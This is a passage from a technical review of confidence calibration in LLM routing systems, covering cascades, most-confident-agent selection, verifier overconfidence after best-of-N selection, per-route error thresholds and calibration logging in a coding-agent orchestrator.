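That is a saving of 3 to 18 percent. The accuracy gains are nine and six questions out of 250, at thresholds chosen on the same questions, so they could be luck. The price ratio of 12 is the ratio of the models' parameter counts, and actual prices may differ.

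For the same reason, a score that predicts errors better can still route worse than one that needs no extra compute. Khan and T (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model that could escalate multiple-choice questions to a 1.7-billion-parameter one in *One Model, Two Precisions*. The entropy of the small model's probabilities over the options needs no extra compute, and it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.68. Asking again with the options in a different order raised this to 0.73. But when Khan and T counted the second pass, the single-pass entropy routed better at equal total compute.

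When the models are close in price, a weak signal may not be worth using. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests escalating from a small judging model to one about three times as expensive when the small judge's repeated scores vary. This variance predicted the small judge's errors with an AUROC of 0.60, and the paper recommends none of the three escalation schemes it tried.

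### Harmful and wasted escalation

Pishehvar and colleagues track two kinds of bad escalation. An escalation is wasted if the small model was already right, and a wasted escalation is also harmful if the large model gets the question wrong. Both rates are shares of the escalated questions, and an operator can calculate them only after grading both models' answers.

The table shows results for the ten-sample GSM8K router as it escalates more questions. The counts come from the published rates and accuracies, and the last row shows the large model on its own.

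| Questions escalated | Wrong answers put right | Both models wrong | Wasted | Harmful | False-uncertainty rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (17%) | 14 | 25 | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) | 4% | 42.4% |
| 92 (37%) | 34 | 50 | 8 (9%) | 2 (2%) | 9% | 50.0% |
| 141 (56%) | 45 | 77 | 19 (13%) | 6 (4%) | 20% | 52.8% |
| 193 (77%) | 50 | 103 | 40 (21%) | 14 (7%) | 43% | 51.6% |
| 223 (89%) | 50 | 106 | 67 (30%) | 19 (9%) | 72% | 49.6% |
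| 250 (100%) | 50 | 107 | 93 (37%) | 22 (9%) | 100% | 48.4% |

Accuracy peaks when the router escalates 56 percent of the questions. At that point, it has escalated 45 of the 50 errors that the large model can fix and left 16 of the 22 questions that only the small model gets right with the small model. By 77 percent, it has escalated all 50 fixable errors, so escalating more questions can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

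The wasted-escalation and false-uncertainty rates have the same numerator, the number of escalated questions that the small model got right, but different denominators. At the peak, these 19 questions are 13 percent of the 141 escalations (the wasted-escalation rate) and 20 percent of the small model's 93 successes (the false-uncertainty rate).

Neither rate includes the largest group, the questions that both models get wrong. At the peak, these make up 77 of the 141 escalations, and they needed a person or a different tool. Only 45 escalations, or 32 percent, corrected a wrong answer, so a wasted rate of 13 percent makes the router look far more efficient than it is. Calibration measures don't reveal the problem either, because the small model's low confidence was justified on all 77 questions.

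PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, is an extreme case. In a small trial, both models failed on 72 percent of the questions because neither had learned the facts. The failure rate looked even higher at first because the program graded only the last sentence of each reply, which often left out the answer. Grading the full reply raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12 to 28 percent. Pishehvar and colleagues dropped PopQA from the study because most of its questions require looking up the answer.

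### Hedging language in a retrieval system

Systems that look up answers can also choose between a search that uses few resources and one that uses more. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) studied a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answers from five passages close in meaning to the question. If the answer sounds uncertain, the system escalates to searching a graph of linked facts but keeps the same language model.

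The confidence score comes from the wording of the answer. Phrases such as "I believe" and admissions of difficulty lower it, and names and numbers raise it. It also depends on the answer's length and whether the answer mentions the people and things in the question. The system escalates when the score is below 0.65. Lathkar ran both searches on 1,800 questions from four datasets and counted a question as needing escalation if the graph search's answer had a higher F1.

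The score had an ECE of 0.107, slightly better than the shop's 0.13. But its AUROC for predicting which questions needed escalation was 0.478, and the rank correlation was −0.036. The system escalated 72 percent of the questions, and 56 percent of those needed it. Since 58 percent of all questions needed it, choosing at random would have done slightly better.

Lathkar concludes that calibrating the confidence score wouldn't help. Across the whole set, the small model's answer was good enough about 42 percent of the time, regardless of its confidence score. Recalibration would therefore move nearly every score to about 0.42, and the router would escalate everything or nothing.

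Two of Lathkar's examples show how tone misleads the router. Asked when a university was founded, the model replied "1876" without hedging and scored 0.91, so the system kept the answer, although the correct year was 1904. On another question, the model wrote that the capital "might be Paris" and scored 0.48. The system escalated, and the graph search also returned Paris.

The average may hide a reversal on questions that require linking three facts. On 160 such questions, confident answers needed escalation more often than hesitant ones, with an AUROC of 0.70. Lathkar suggests that the model finds passages about both ends of the chain and fills in the missing link from memory. If so, a router could use the score by interpreting it differently for each type of question. A classifier that combined the confidence scores with features of the question and the retrieved passages reached an AUROC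 of 0.69, compared with 0.56 without the confidence scores. But on a second sample of 200 three-fact questions, the AUROC for the reversal fell to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. Lathkar attributes the drop to the very short reference answers in that sample, which made F1 a noisy label.

Routing also had very little room to improve the answers. Averaged over the four datasets, using graph search for every question gave an F1 of 0.472, and a perfect router would have reached 0.480. Lathkar's best router avoided 28 percent of the graph searches but scored 0.426, which is worse than always using graph search.

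## Letting the most confident of several agents answer

Some systems send the same request to several agents at once. Each agent states an answer and a confidence, and the router gives the turn to the agent with the highest confidence. This is easy to build because any agent can write a number beside its answer and the operator doesn't have to choose a threshold.

As with the router that chose among several models by price, a given confidence score has to correspond to the same accuracy for every agent. The router still picks the right agent if all of them overstate their confidence by 15 points. But if only one does, it can be chosen over a more accurate agent, and the operator has no threshold to adjust to correct this.

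### Three copies of one model

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) audits a system of this kind at Argonne National Laboratory. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, worked together on each of 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. Before each turn, every copy privately filled in a form with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The router gave the turn to the copy with the highest confidence, and ties went to the first one listed. That copy then wrote a message to the group without seeing the others' forms. After four turns the copies voted on an answer, and an evaluator with the reference answer told them whether they had to try again.

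The group eventually solved 89 percent of the problems, compared with 79 percent for a single agent revising its own work, but it used 12.8 times as many tokens. Across the agents' 23,391 private answers, accuracy was only 52 percent, while mean stated confidence was 79 percent. Hard problems probably contributed more of these answers because they took more turns. Confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.72.

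### How ECE fell to 0.008

Jiang and colleagues recalibrated the scores by fitting a map on half of the problems and testing it on the other half, then swapping the halves. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 |
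| After isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 |
| Constant forecast of 0.518 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.5 |

Part of the improvement in ECE is mechanical, because isotonic regression fits almost exactly what ECE measures. It would bring ECE close to zero even if the original score were useless. The ECE of 0.008 also depends on the choice of bins. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, ECE after isotonic regression was between 0.028 and 0.047.

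The Brier score can't approach zero in this way. The constant forecast scores 0.250, already better than the stated confidences. So of the 0.094 improvement, about 0.052 came from lowering the confidences to a realistic level. The remaining 0.042 came from the score's resolution, which a constant forecast lacks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports Brier scores next to ECE for the same reason.

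The correction makes a large difference to anyone who applies a threshold to the score. A threshold of 0.7 on the stated confidences accepted 75 percent of the answers, and 59 percent of those were right. After isotonic regression, the same threshold accepted 14 percent, and 91 percent of those were right.

### Why the routing rule hardly mattered

Jiang and colleagues then checked how often other rules would have picked a right answer from the same private forms, using the 9,653 turns in which at least one copy had given a usable answer.

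| Rule for choosing an answer | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence, ties to the first listed | 49.7% |
| Highest confidence, ties broken at random | 49.3% |
| Random choice among usable answers | 49.0% |
| Majority vote | 49.6% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 50.1% |
| Trained predictor of correctness | 49.9% |
| Perfect choice | 54.9% |

The five fixed rules are within 1.1 points of one another, and choosing at random is nearly as good as choosing the most confident copy. The system's own rule picked a right answer in 90.6 percent of the turns where one was available, but a random choice would have done so in about 89 percent.

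The copies agreed too often for the rule to matter. They came from the same model and were sampled without randomness, and they gave both a right and a wrong answer in only about 1,184 of 11,122 turns. In those turns, the right answer had the higher confidence in 57 percent of comparisons, counting each tie as half, and about a third of the comparisons were ties. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found even more ties in debates between copies of one model. In more than half of the teams built from a Qwen or a Ministral model, every agent stated exactly the same confidence.

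The overall AUROC of 0.72 does not show this weakness because it compares answers to different problems. Suppose all three copies output a confidence of 0.95 on an easy problem and are right, then output 0.60 on a hard one and are wrong. AUROC would be perfect, but the scores would not help choose which copy should answer either problem.

The trained predictor also picked right answers no more often than the other rules, even though its AUROC was 0.81, well above the 0.72 of stated confidence. Its strongest input was the discussion round number, which helps predict whether an answer is right but is the same for all three copies in a given turn. An operator should therefore measure how well a score ranks the answers to a single request, because this kind of router compares only those answers.

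### When a random choice is better

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, and with multiple-choice biology questions.

| | gpt-oss, mathematics | gpt-oss, biology | Gemma, biology | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 79% | 73% | 88% | 84% |
| Accuracy of private answers | 52% | 59% | 49% | 49% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
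| ECE as stated | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.438 | 0.443 |
| ECE after isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Right answers, highest confidence | 49.7% | 53.2% | 39.9% | 36.2% |
| Right answers, random choice | 49.0% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 47.4% |
| Right answers, perfect choice | 54.9% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.6% |

With Gemma, choosing the most confident agent did 5.6 points worse than choosing at random on biology and 11.2 points worse on mathematics. A perfect choice would have beaten a random one by 15 points on biology and 9 on mathematics, so the Gemma groups had more to gain from a good rule than the gpt-oss group did.

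On mathematics, Gemma's AUROC was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. On biology, it was slightly above 0.5, but the most confident agent was still a poor choice, again probably because AUROC mixes comparisons within a question with comparisons between questions.

The random rule had a small advantage because it chose only among answers the program could read, while the confidence rule could pick an unreadable one. This probably explains little of the gap, since 98.4 percent of Gemma's forms were readable. The paper gives no margins of error for the three added settings, so the 3.7-point deficit for gpt-oss on biology is less certain than the larger gaps.

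The score with the worst ranking has the lowest ECE in the table, 0.001. Isotonic regression can't reverse a score that falls as accuracy rises, so it flattened Gemma's confidences towards the 49 percent base rate. The Brier score afterwards was about 0.246, barely better than the 0.250 of a constant forecast.

### The answer that won the turn and the answer given

In one mathematics problem, the right answer was 27. The three copies privately answered 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78. The tie rule happened to pick the copy that had answered 27, but that copy then worked through the problem in its message to the group and concluded that the answer was 24. The group recovered in the next round.

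The spoken answer differed from the private one in 20.4 percent of the 9,436 turns where both were readable. For difficult cases, gpt-oss itself judged whether two answers were equivalent. When Jiang and colleagues used two Gemma models as judges instead, the figure was 26 to 27 percent. Of the changed answers, 62 percent matched nothing the speaker could have copied from the discussion, so the model had apparently solved the problem again.

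Of the 1,927 changes, about 335 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 495 did the reverse, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 points over all turns. In the other three settings, the changes raised accuracy by 0.9 points for gpt-oss on biology, 3.3 for Gemma on biology and 12.2 for Gemma on mathematics. Forcing agents to repeat their private answers would have lowered accuracy in those three settings, at least for the turn in question.

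The private answer and the final one need separate labels. The agent attached its confidence to the private answer, so checking that confidence must use the private answer's label. Whether the route succeeds must be judged by what the agent finally says or does, since that is what the user receives. In the main audit, the two labels disagree in about 830 of the 9,436 turns, or 9 percent. For Gemma on mathematics, labelling by the spoken answer would make the winning agents look 12 points less overconfident than they were about the answers they had scored. If an agent at the shop proposes an $80 refund with a confidence of 0.9 and then issues $72, the shop should record both amounts.

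### How much stated confidence differs between models

Unlike copies of one model, different models may not share a confidence scale. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much their scales differ. It asked 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. A human volunteer also answered all 200, with internet access and one minute per question.

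The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from each accuracy and gives the Brier score for always stating that accuracy as the confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
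| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score, partly because a model that is right more often has less uncertainty to predict. Opus improved on its constant forecast by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040. Opus also scored better on a version of ECE that smooths the calibration curve instead of binning it, at 0.059 against 0.115. The volunteer improved on a constant forecast by more than either model.

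ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25 percent. That baseline is too strict for models that know many of the answers. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, missed it with a score of 0.191, but a constant forecast at its accuracy would have scored 0.220. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the only model that falls far short of its own constant forecast.

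Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidences were either near 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent, while Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories. A router that compared their raw confidences would give Flash-Lite turns that should have gone to Opus.

Newer models differ too. In the harder half of Sánchez's test on financial documents, six models had to find the evidence in a full folder of files. This table covers only the answers they gave with a confidence of 90 or more.

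| Model | Answers at 90 or above | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93.1% | 91.8% |

The three models with the highest stated confidence were also the least accurate. Together they were right on 80 percent of these answers, compared with 91 percent for the other three. A router that picked the answer with the highest stated confidence would therefore tend to choose one from a less accurate model. The test was small, and its grading program had faults that favoured some models, so the exact gap is uncertain.

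A model can also have a low calibration error because it nearly always fails and reports low confidence. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on proving 398 results in theoretical computer science. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted proof 18.1 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 10.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of at most 2.5 points, but it succeeded no more than 2.3 percent of the time at any setting.

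### Putting different models on one scale

The usual remedy is to fit a separate calibration map for each agent, since a single shared map would leave the order of their confidences unchanged apart from ties. *Auto-Fill* (2026) does this for three specialised models that fill gaps in data tables. One gets its confidence from token probabilities, another states a probability, and the third runs code and counts how many known rows it reproduces. Isotonic regression converts each kind of score into a success rate, which the system then compares across models. ReConcile, a debate system described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), rescales the agents' stated confidences before using them to weight votes.

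Fitting a separate calibration map for each agent requires labelled outcomes from every agent, and some groups do well without these maps. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested 24 groups of models that answer questions about images, using 34 confidence measures on 20 datasets. For most groups, selecting answers with at least one uncalibrated measure beat the group's best single model. But the best measure changed with the group, the dataset and the wording of the prompt, and a poorly suited measure could do worse than that single model.

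Comparing confidence between models is fragile, as a router choosing between GLM-4.6V and Qwen 3.5 shows. The router measured confidence as the probability of the token for "true". GLM wraps its reply in formatting, so a program that read only the first token measured almost no confidence in any of GLM's answers. The router therefore nearly always chose Qwen and scored 72.5 percent on a set of university-level questions, about the same as Qwen alone. When the program read the right token, the router began choosing GLM's overconfident answers and its score fell to 66.7 percent. On one question from another dataset, GLM had 98.9 percent confidence in a wrong answer, while Qwen had 6 percent confidence in the right one.

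Smith and Ferrie recommend starting with several answers from one strong model, because the answers' confidence scores share a scale and the worst case is still that model's normal performance. Choosing among three answers from the reasoning version of Qwen 3.5 by the same kind of confidence raised accuracy on a set of visual mathematics problems from about 81 to 84 percent.

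## A calibrated verifier that becomes overconfident after selection and routing

A router that picks the most confident of several agents can go wrong because the agents don't share a confidence scale. Scoring every answer with a single model removes that problem, but choosing the highest-scoring answer still changes how often answers with a given score are right. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured this change on a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proposed answer and gives the probability that the answer is right. Of the single answers that the verifier scored between 80 and 90 percent, 92 percent were right, so the scores were slightly too low. When the verifier scored 32 answers to each problem and only the highest-scoring one was kept, just 78 percent of the answers kept in that same band were right.

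Zhuang and colleagues tested their own models. The 9-billion-parameter verifier comes from StartLux, where three of the six authors work. But their selection experiments also included two decision models from other developers and four chat models, and two separate studies, described below, found related failures.

### Why the winning score tends to be too high

Suppose the shop's small model drafts 30 replies to the lamp request, each with a 70 percent chance of being right. A verifier scores them with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The reply with the largest upward error gets the highest score. A single reply's score averages 70 percent, but the highest of three scores averages about 74 percent and the highest of 30 about 80 percent, even though each reply still has a 70 percent chance of being right.

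*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A manager who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three equally good options and about two with thirty. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), it falls to 0.21 standard deviations when the true values of the three options are two standard deviations apart.

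*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the case where the options vary in quality. Leaving aside any error that all the options share,

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. κ is the number of standard deviations by which the highest score exceeds the average, and it grows with the number of options. If h² is 0.75 and the winner scores 10 points above the average, its real advantage is about 7.5 points. In the lamp example h² is zero, so the winner's whole advantage is error.

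The remedy is to pull each score towards the average, more strongly the noisier it is. Ordinary recalibration does this too. If 70 percent of the answers are right at every score, isotonic regression replaces every score with 70 percent, and the winner's score is no longer too high. So this simple form of the optimizer's curse can't explain why a verifier that is calibrated on single answers becomes overconfident after selection.

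### The candidates share a difficulty

The remaining error arises because all the candidates answer the same problem. Suppose half the shop's requests are easy and half are hard, and the verifier scores every answer either 0.86 or 0.30.

| | Share of answers scored 0.86 | Accuracy at 0.86 | Accuracy at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Hard requests | 20% | 50% | 20% |

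The verifier is perfectly calibrated on single answers. Four fifths of the answers scored 0.86 belong to easy requests, so the overall accuracy at that score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 percent. The same calculation for the lower score gives 30 percent.

Now let the router collect several answers to each request and return one with the highest score.

| Candidates per request | Easy requests with a winner at 0.86 | Hard requests with a winner at 0.86 | Accuracy of winners at 0.86 |
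|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 83% |
| 4 | over 99% | 59% | 78% |
| 16 | over 99% | 97% | 73% |
| 32 | over 99% | over 99% | 73% |

With enough attempts, almost every hard request gets at least one answer that scores 0.86. Hard requests therefore make up half of the selected answers at that score, compared with a fifth of the single answers. Selection still raises the share of requests answered correctly from 58 to 73 percent, but the router now assigns a confidence of 0.86 to answers that are right 73 percent of the time.

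Zhuang and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that easier problems tend to get higher scores, that at any given score answers to easier problems are at least as likely to be right, and that candidates are independent once the difficulty is fixed. Under these assumptions, adding candidates can never raise the accuracy of winners at a given score. A verifier that is calibrated on single answers therefore gives winners a confidence that is either correct or too high.

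They checked the first assumption by using the average score of the competing answers as a rough measure of how easy a problem is. Among answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy was 75.6 percent on the hardest-looking problems, 93.4 percent in the middle group and 98.3 percent on the easiest-looking ones. The result fits the assumption but doesn't prove it, because the average score is only a stand-in for difficulty. It also shows that a router loses useful information if it keeps only the winning answer's score.

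### What escalation reveals about a request

A cascade can make a calibrated model overconfident without comparing any candidates. Suppose the shop's large model is calibrated when it answers every request, so 90 percent of its answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right. The small model was also confident on two thirds of those requests, and the large model gets 95 percent of them right. The small model was doubtful on the other third, and the large model gets 80 percent of them right. A cascade sends the large model only the requests the small model doubts, so only 80 percent of the large model's answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right.

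A large model can be less accurate on escalated requests and still be calibrated, as long as its confidence falls by the same amount. On the GSM8K questions that Pishehvar and colleagues used, the large model got 48 percent right overall but only 32 percent of those the small model had got wrong. Calibration fails when, among answers with the same final confidence, those the small model doubted are more likely to be wrong.

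Zhuang and colleagues studied this mostly within single models. Their AutoThink models first give a probability for each option without reasoning. If the highest is below 0.9, the model writes out its reasoning and gives a second set of probabilities. The final confidence is then a weighted average of the two sets, with three quarters of the weight on the second. In one case about a request to export data, the model first gave 0.57 to escalating the request and 0.41 to approving it. While reasoning, it found an exception in the policy and raised the probability of approval, the right answer, to 0.995, which made the final confidence 0.85.

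In 11 of 12 models that Zhuang and colleagues tested with a gate of this kind, the decisions sent to reasoning were less accurate than the others at the same reported confidence. When a task needs calculation, though, the decisions with doubtful first answers may be the ones that reasoning will fix, and the confidence afterwards is then too low. An operator therefore can't correct for escalation by subtracting a fixed amount from the reported confidence.

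An operator can use logs to check whether a correction is needed by grouping the final answers by their final confidence and testing whether, within each group, the first score still ranks right answers above wrong ones. Zhuang and colleagues measured this with AUROC across 36 combinations of model and dataset, and found a rank correlation of −0.88 between the result and the accuracy difference between the two routes. The better the first score still ranked the answers, the less accurate the escalated answers tended to be relative to the rest.

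### Calibrating what the router returns

The remedy that Zhuang and colleagues propose, policy-aware calibration, fits the correction to the router's output and leaves the models unchanged. For a cascade or a reasoning gate, it has four steps:

1. Run the router on labelled tasks exactly as it will run in use. Record each answer it returns, the final confidence and the score that decided the route.
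2. Sort the returned answers into groups by that routing score, with about the same number in each.
3. Within each group, use isotonic regression to map the final confidence to the observed accuracy.
4. Set the threshold for accepting an answer separately on each route, using graded answers from that route.

A router that picks the best of several candidates needs a different second step. The operator fits a logistic regression on the winner's score, the average score of all the candidates, the number of candidates, and the logarithm of that number, then applies isotonic regression. In the shop's example with 32 candidates, the average score is about 0.75 on easy requests and 0.41 on hard ones. The new map could therefore split the winners at 0.86 into groups at 0.95 and 0.50, which improves the ranking as well as the calibration.

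Without this correction, scores calibrated conventionally on single answers were too high for the winner of 16 candidates in 111 of 113 pairings of an answering model with a verifier. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. The table gives mean confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Router | Conventional calibration | Policy-aware calibration |
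|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 to 32 candidates, on unseen datasets | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Reasoning on 10 to 50 percent of decisions | up to +16 on decisions sent to reasoning | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Cascade that escalates 30 percent | +2.3 to +8.4 on escalated decisions | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Selection followed by reasoning | +2.1 to +7.3 with the most candidates | −1.4 to +0.7 |
| Another developer's system that defers 30 percent | −10.7 to +18.1 on deferred decisions | −7.4 to +4.4 |

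Across all 184 of the paper's own settings, including some not in the table, the gaps ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 points before the correction and from −2.7 to +2.1 points after it. Each gap is an average over one setting, so opposite errors can cancel and the true calibration errors may be larger.

The correction also depends on labels from the right kind of task. When Zhuang and colleagues fitted the maps on one collection of problems and applied them to unseen datasets, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained. The other developer's system, the only one whose records the researchers didn't produce, still had the largest errors in the table.

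### Thresholds that miss their target

Selection also undermines guarantees on the error rate. Like Badshah and colleagues, Zhuang and colleagues certified thresholds with the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate. They tested the thresholds in a fixed order and stopped at the first failure, so they didn't need the stricter version of the limit.

With a target of 5 percent errors and 16 candidates per problem, error rates exceeded the target in 44 of 67 pairings when thresholds were certified on single answers, and in none when they were certified on the selected answers. With 32 candidates on unseen datasets, the StartLux verifiers with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters had error rates of 10.1, 9.3 and 7.6 percent under the single-answer thresholds. Certifying on selected answers lowered these rates to between 3.5 and 4.3 percent.

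A threshold that meets the target for the whole system can still fail on one route. If 90 percent of accepted answers come from the first model with a 2 percent error rate, and the other 10 percent come from the escalated route with a 30 percent error rate, the overall error rate is 4.8 percent. Something similar happened on a set of difficult decisions in Chinese. With a conventional threshold and a 5 percent target, about 27 to 28 percent of the accepted answers from the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning route were wrong. With separate thresholds, the system accepted no answers from that route, and its overall error rate was 4.6 percent.

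Treating the routes separately can also let an operator accept more answers. On other held-out decisions, Zhuang and colleagues could accept only 2 percent of the same model's answers at a 5 percent error target, because some of its most confident direct answers were wrong. When they accepted only answers that had gone through reasoning, coverage rose to 23 percent.

*SAGE-CP* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) found the same problem in image classification. Its system stops after one model if the image looks clear and otherwise consults up to three more. It returns a set of labels that should include the right one 90 percent of the time. With one threshold for all images, the system met this target overall on ten datasets, but on the worse of the two routes the sets included the right label only 62 percent of the time on average. Using a separate threshold for each route raised this to 89 percent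 without extra model runs, while the average set grew from 1.9 to 2.2 labels.

Simple arithmetic shows how bad the hidden failure can get. If a route handles a share π of the images and the overall target is 90 percent, the success rate on that route can be as low as

1 − 0.10 / π

A route with a quarter of the images can fall to 60 percent, and one with a tenth or less can fail every time. An overall figure therefore protects the rarest routes least, and these routes also have the fewest labelled examples. When Akhtar and Tanveer split the system into four routes, the smallest group averaged 13 labelled images. In 27 of 50 runs, at least one route had fewer than the nine images needed for a 90 percent guarantee, so the system had to return every possible label there.

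### When a guarantee accepts almost nothing

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested selection with far fewer labels, using 74 mathematics problems for one 4-billion-parameter model and 122 for another. For each model, Balaji certified thresholds on single answers for two scores, a probe and a summary of the token probabilities, then applied them to the best of 32 answers. In three of the four combinations of model and score, the error rate among accepted answers rose above the target, in the worst case from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. In the fourth, it hardly changed, at about 0.7 times the target.

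Certifying on selected answers, an approach that Jin and Ren (2024) develop in general form in *Confidence on the Focal*, restored the guarantee. But coverage then fell to 0.5 percent or less in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, which used the strongest score, coverage rose from 9 to 22 percent because selection had pushed that model's overall error rate below the target.

A valid guarantee on a small sample can also be weaker than it seems. Balaji's procedure allows a 10 percent chance of issuing a threshold that misses the target, and it counts issuing no threshold as a success. If it issues a threshold in 14 percent of attempts, up to 71 percent of those thresholds (10 of every 14) could miss the target without breaking the guarantee. In a simulation where Balaji knew the true error rates, the standard procedure missed the target in at most 0.3 percent of all attempts. But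 operators use only the thresholds that are issued, and in one setting 69 percent of the few issued thresholds missed the target. Most of the misses were small.

So an operator should measure calibration on the answers the router returns, separately for each route, and report the coverage and number of labelled answers with each result. The measurement holds only for the router that produced those answers. Zhuang and colleagues warn that a change in the number of candidates, the escalation rate, the answering model or the kind of task may require new calibration and thresholds. In the shop's example, raising the number of candidates from 4 to 16 lowers the accuracy of answers scored 0.86 from 78 to 73 percent.

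## Keeping a calibration log in a deployed router

A router's calibration can change whenever its models, settings or traffic change, so an operator needs to keep collecting graded decisions. Bernstein, an open-source program that hands coding tasks to AI agents, has a built-in log for this. It schedules tasks with ordinary code and, according to Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration*, never uses a language model to choose the next task. The documentation describes a design but reports no results. Figures in its examples, such as a 91 percent success rate for one model on backend tasks, appear to be sample output.

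### What Bernstein records

Bernstein adds a line to a file each time the router or a judge produces a probability. Its *Calibration (Brier score + reliability report)* lists four fields for each line: the kind of decision, the predicted probability, the outcome and the time. The outcome stays empty until the result is available, then becomes 1 or 0. A command computes the Brier score, ECE (with ten bins by default) and the values for a calibration curve. The operator can limit the report to a recent period or to one kind of decision.

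In the documentation, a router counts as calibrated if its Brier score is below 0.05 and miscalibrated if it is above 0.15. But the Brier score also depends on the difficulty of the tasks, so these cut-offs can misclassify routers. A router that always states 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. A router that states 0.85 for tasks that always succeed scores 0.0225 and passes, although its confidence is 15 points too low. The figures for each bin are a better measure of calibration than the overall Brier score.

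The four fields also don't identify the model or the task. Bernstein's *Decision log* describes a separate file that holds both, along with a decision number and the scores of the rejected options. The calibration record's documented fields don't include a decision number, so an operator who wants a curve for each model would have to add that number.

### A ledger of past success

Bernstein's second mechanism ignores a model's self-rated confidence because, according to *Empirical confidence from outcome history*, it is uncorrelated with correctness. That claim is too strong, since stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.81 in Cacioli's tests, but past results are a reasonable alternative to self-ratings.

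The ledger stores one row per outcome, filed under the role (such as backend or testing) and the model. A review verdict can arrive hours after the run, so Bernstein adds the row when the verdict arrives and doesn't change the record of the run. The router's confidence in a model for a given role is the share of successes among all the rows for that role and model. Every backend task sent to the same model therefore gets the same confidence, however hard the task is.

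When the ledger has fewer than five rows, it returns no value and the router uses its bandit, a learning rule that usually picks the option with the best record and sometimes tries another. Bernstein's *Model Routing & Escalation* sets the share of these trials at 10 percent. If the bandit also has fewer than five observations, the router uses a fixed ranking that assigns models scores of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 based on general ability.

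Five outcomes give only a rough estimate of a success rate. After four successes in five, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate given a count, runs from 0.38 to 0.96. After 80 in 100, it runs from 0.71 to 0.87. Yet under the documented order, five rows in the ledger take priority over any number of bandit observations.

The bandit has a similar weakness. Bernstein skips the cheaper model for a role once it has at least five observations and a success rate below 80 percent. A model with a true success rate of 90 percent has an 8 percent chance of failing this test on its first five tasks, while one with a true rate of 60 percent has a 34 percent chance of passing. A model skipped because of bad luck then gets fewer tasks on which to improve its record.

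### How many outcomes a confidence band needs

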